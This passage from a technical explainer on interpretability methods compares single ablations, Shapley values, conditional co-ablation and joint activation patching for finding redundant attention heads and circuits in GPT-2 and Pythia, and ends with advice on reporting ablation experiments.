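Neuroscientists already had a way to score parts that cover for one another. In 2004, Alon Keinan and colleagues proposed damaging many combinations of parts and giving each part its Shapley value, the measure that Ghorbani and Zou later used for image classifiers. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* explains the motive for damaging parts in combination. Most studies had removed one gene or brain region at a time and often saw little effect, because duplicates and alternative pathways compensated.

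In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared this approach with single lesions in a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders and whose wiring was designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 made almost no difference. Yet cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though removing the neuron also removed that connection. Perhaps without this connection the neuron sent misleading signals, which would be worse than sending none.

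Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal, and neuron 0 ranked as the most important in the network. Single lesions had identified two neurons that reduced the network's performance, but the Shapley values identified a different one.

For the invented heads from the beginning, the different scores would be:

| Score | A, with backup B | Backup B | A, with opponent C | Opponent C |
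|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Loss when removed after the other | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

With only two heads, a Shapley value is the average of the two rows above it. It counts B's ability to replace A, and it correctly shows that C works against the answer. But it doesn't show that B matters mainly when A is missing, because a head that always contributed 1.2 would get the same value. Conditional co-ablation does show this, provided the researcher already knows about A.

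*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares Shapley values to dividing credit among the players in an orchestra. Each violinist gets a small share because the others can cover for one missing player, but the shares of the whole string section add up to a large total. The value also doesn't show when a player contributed.

### The cost of testing combinations

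With *n* parts there are 2ⁿ possible sets of removals, which, as *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* notes, researchers can hardly ever test in full. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the approximate numbers of interventions are:

| Method | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Removing each head alone | 144 |
| Conditional co-ablation with three known heads | 283 |
| Removing every pair | 10,296 |
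| Estimating Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | 144,000 |
| Removing every group of three | 487,344 |
| Removing every possible group | 2 × 10⁴³ |

Each intervention has to run on a whole set of test sentences. With 48 sentences, conditional co-ablation took Gong and colleagues about six seconds in GPT-2 small and six minutes in a model with 8 billion parameters.

Conditional co-ablation takes little compute because the researcher supplies the primary heads, but single ablations may miss those heads. Noising ranked the three name movers 10th, 12th and 142nd, while denoising ranked them in the top three. A researcher could therefore use denoising to find the primary heads and conditional co-ablation to find their backups, although nobody seems to have tested this combination. The list of primary heads doesn't have to be complete, since Gong and colleagues reached 0.94 with only one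 name mover. Adding unrelated heads does more harm, and four of them reduced the result to 0.74.

### Effects that no single patch can show

Patching one head at a time leaves some questions open, no matter how many heads a researcher patches. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers an earlier head A that feeds a later head B. Patching A lets B respond, and patching B leaves A as it was. Neither patch shows what B would contribute if A had changed and B had some value other than its natural response.

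In an invented example, let *a* and *b* be the distances of the two outputs from their normal values, and suppose that B always responds to A with *b = a*. Two different rules could describe the score:

score = a + b

score = a + b + 5a(b − a)

Patching B alone keeps *a* at zero, and patching A alone keeps *b* equal to *a*. The extra term is zero in both cases, so the two rules agree whenever only one component is patched. But if a researcher sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, the rules give 1 and −4.

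Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single patches can miss. If the score is a cubic polynomial in two outputs, it has ten coefficients, and single patches determine only seven combinations of them. With five outputs, it has 56 coefficients, and single patches determine only 16 combinations. These figures assume that each output responds linearly to the others. In 185 runs on real models, the terms that single patches could miss always had some effect on single-patch results, but joint patches usually revealed them far more clearly.

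The remedy is to run the missing combinations. Kadu and colleagues set both heads to chosen values *u* and *v*, with 0 standing for a head's normal output, and calculated:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If *T* is zero, B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. Kadu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, with the steering heads as A and the name movers as B. *T* was typically 2.62% of the name mover's own effect, although the largest value in a typical run was 17.4%. Values were also small in a preregistered repeat on 24 new sentences. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' values were too close to rounding error, so Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory.

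The small values of *T* are consistent with the interaction of −2.281 for head 9.9. The interaction compares two whole prompts, so it includes everything that can alter the name mover's effect. *T* is measured by changing one steering head while holding the name mover at a chosen output. This blocks the main way steering heads work, which is by changing where the name movers attend.

Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict the missing combinations by fitting a cubic polynomial to the single patches. The typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 if they had assumed no interaction, so the fit could not replace measuring the combinations directly.

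Redundancy can also make the circuit ambiguous. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search on five Pythia models and extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence. The search repeatedly removes the connection that matters least. When two connections can replace each other, small differences in the input can decide which one it keeps. Circuits extracted with common words looked different from those extracted with rare words, but each also worked on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. Finding different circuits is therefore not good evidence that a model uses different mechanisms.

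### Reporting an ablation

Several of these disagreements would have been easier to resolve if every study had reported the same basic details. The experiments and the advice of their authors suggest the following practice:

- **Prompts and replacement values.** Name both, since changing the corrupted sentence was enough to drop head 5.5 from second place to outside the top 26. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when exploring, and a wide range of differences when testing a finished circuit.
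- **Both directions.** Report noising and denoising effects together. A large gap shows that the head's importance depends on the rest of the model.
- **The separate logits.** A patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the wrong answer instead of helping the right one, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's logit too.
- **Sizes as well as ranks.** A ranking can place a head near the top even though its effect has barely changed.
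- **Matched controls.** Compare a joint ablation with the removal of other heads that do similar damage, as Gong and colleagues did with their 16 wrong sets.
- **Repeated searches.** Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results.
- **Limits set in advance.** Kadu and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how small an interaction must be to ignore, measuring the rounding error, and calling a comparison unresolved if the effects are too small to distinguish from it.
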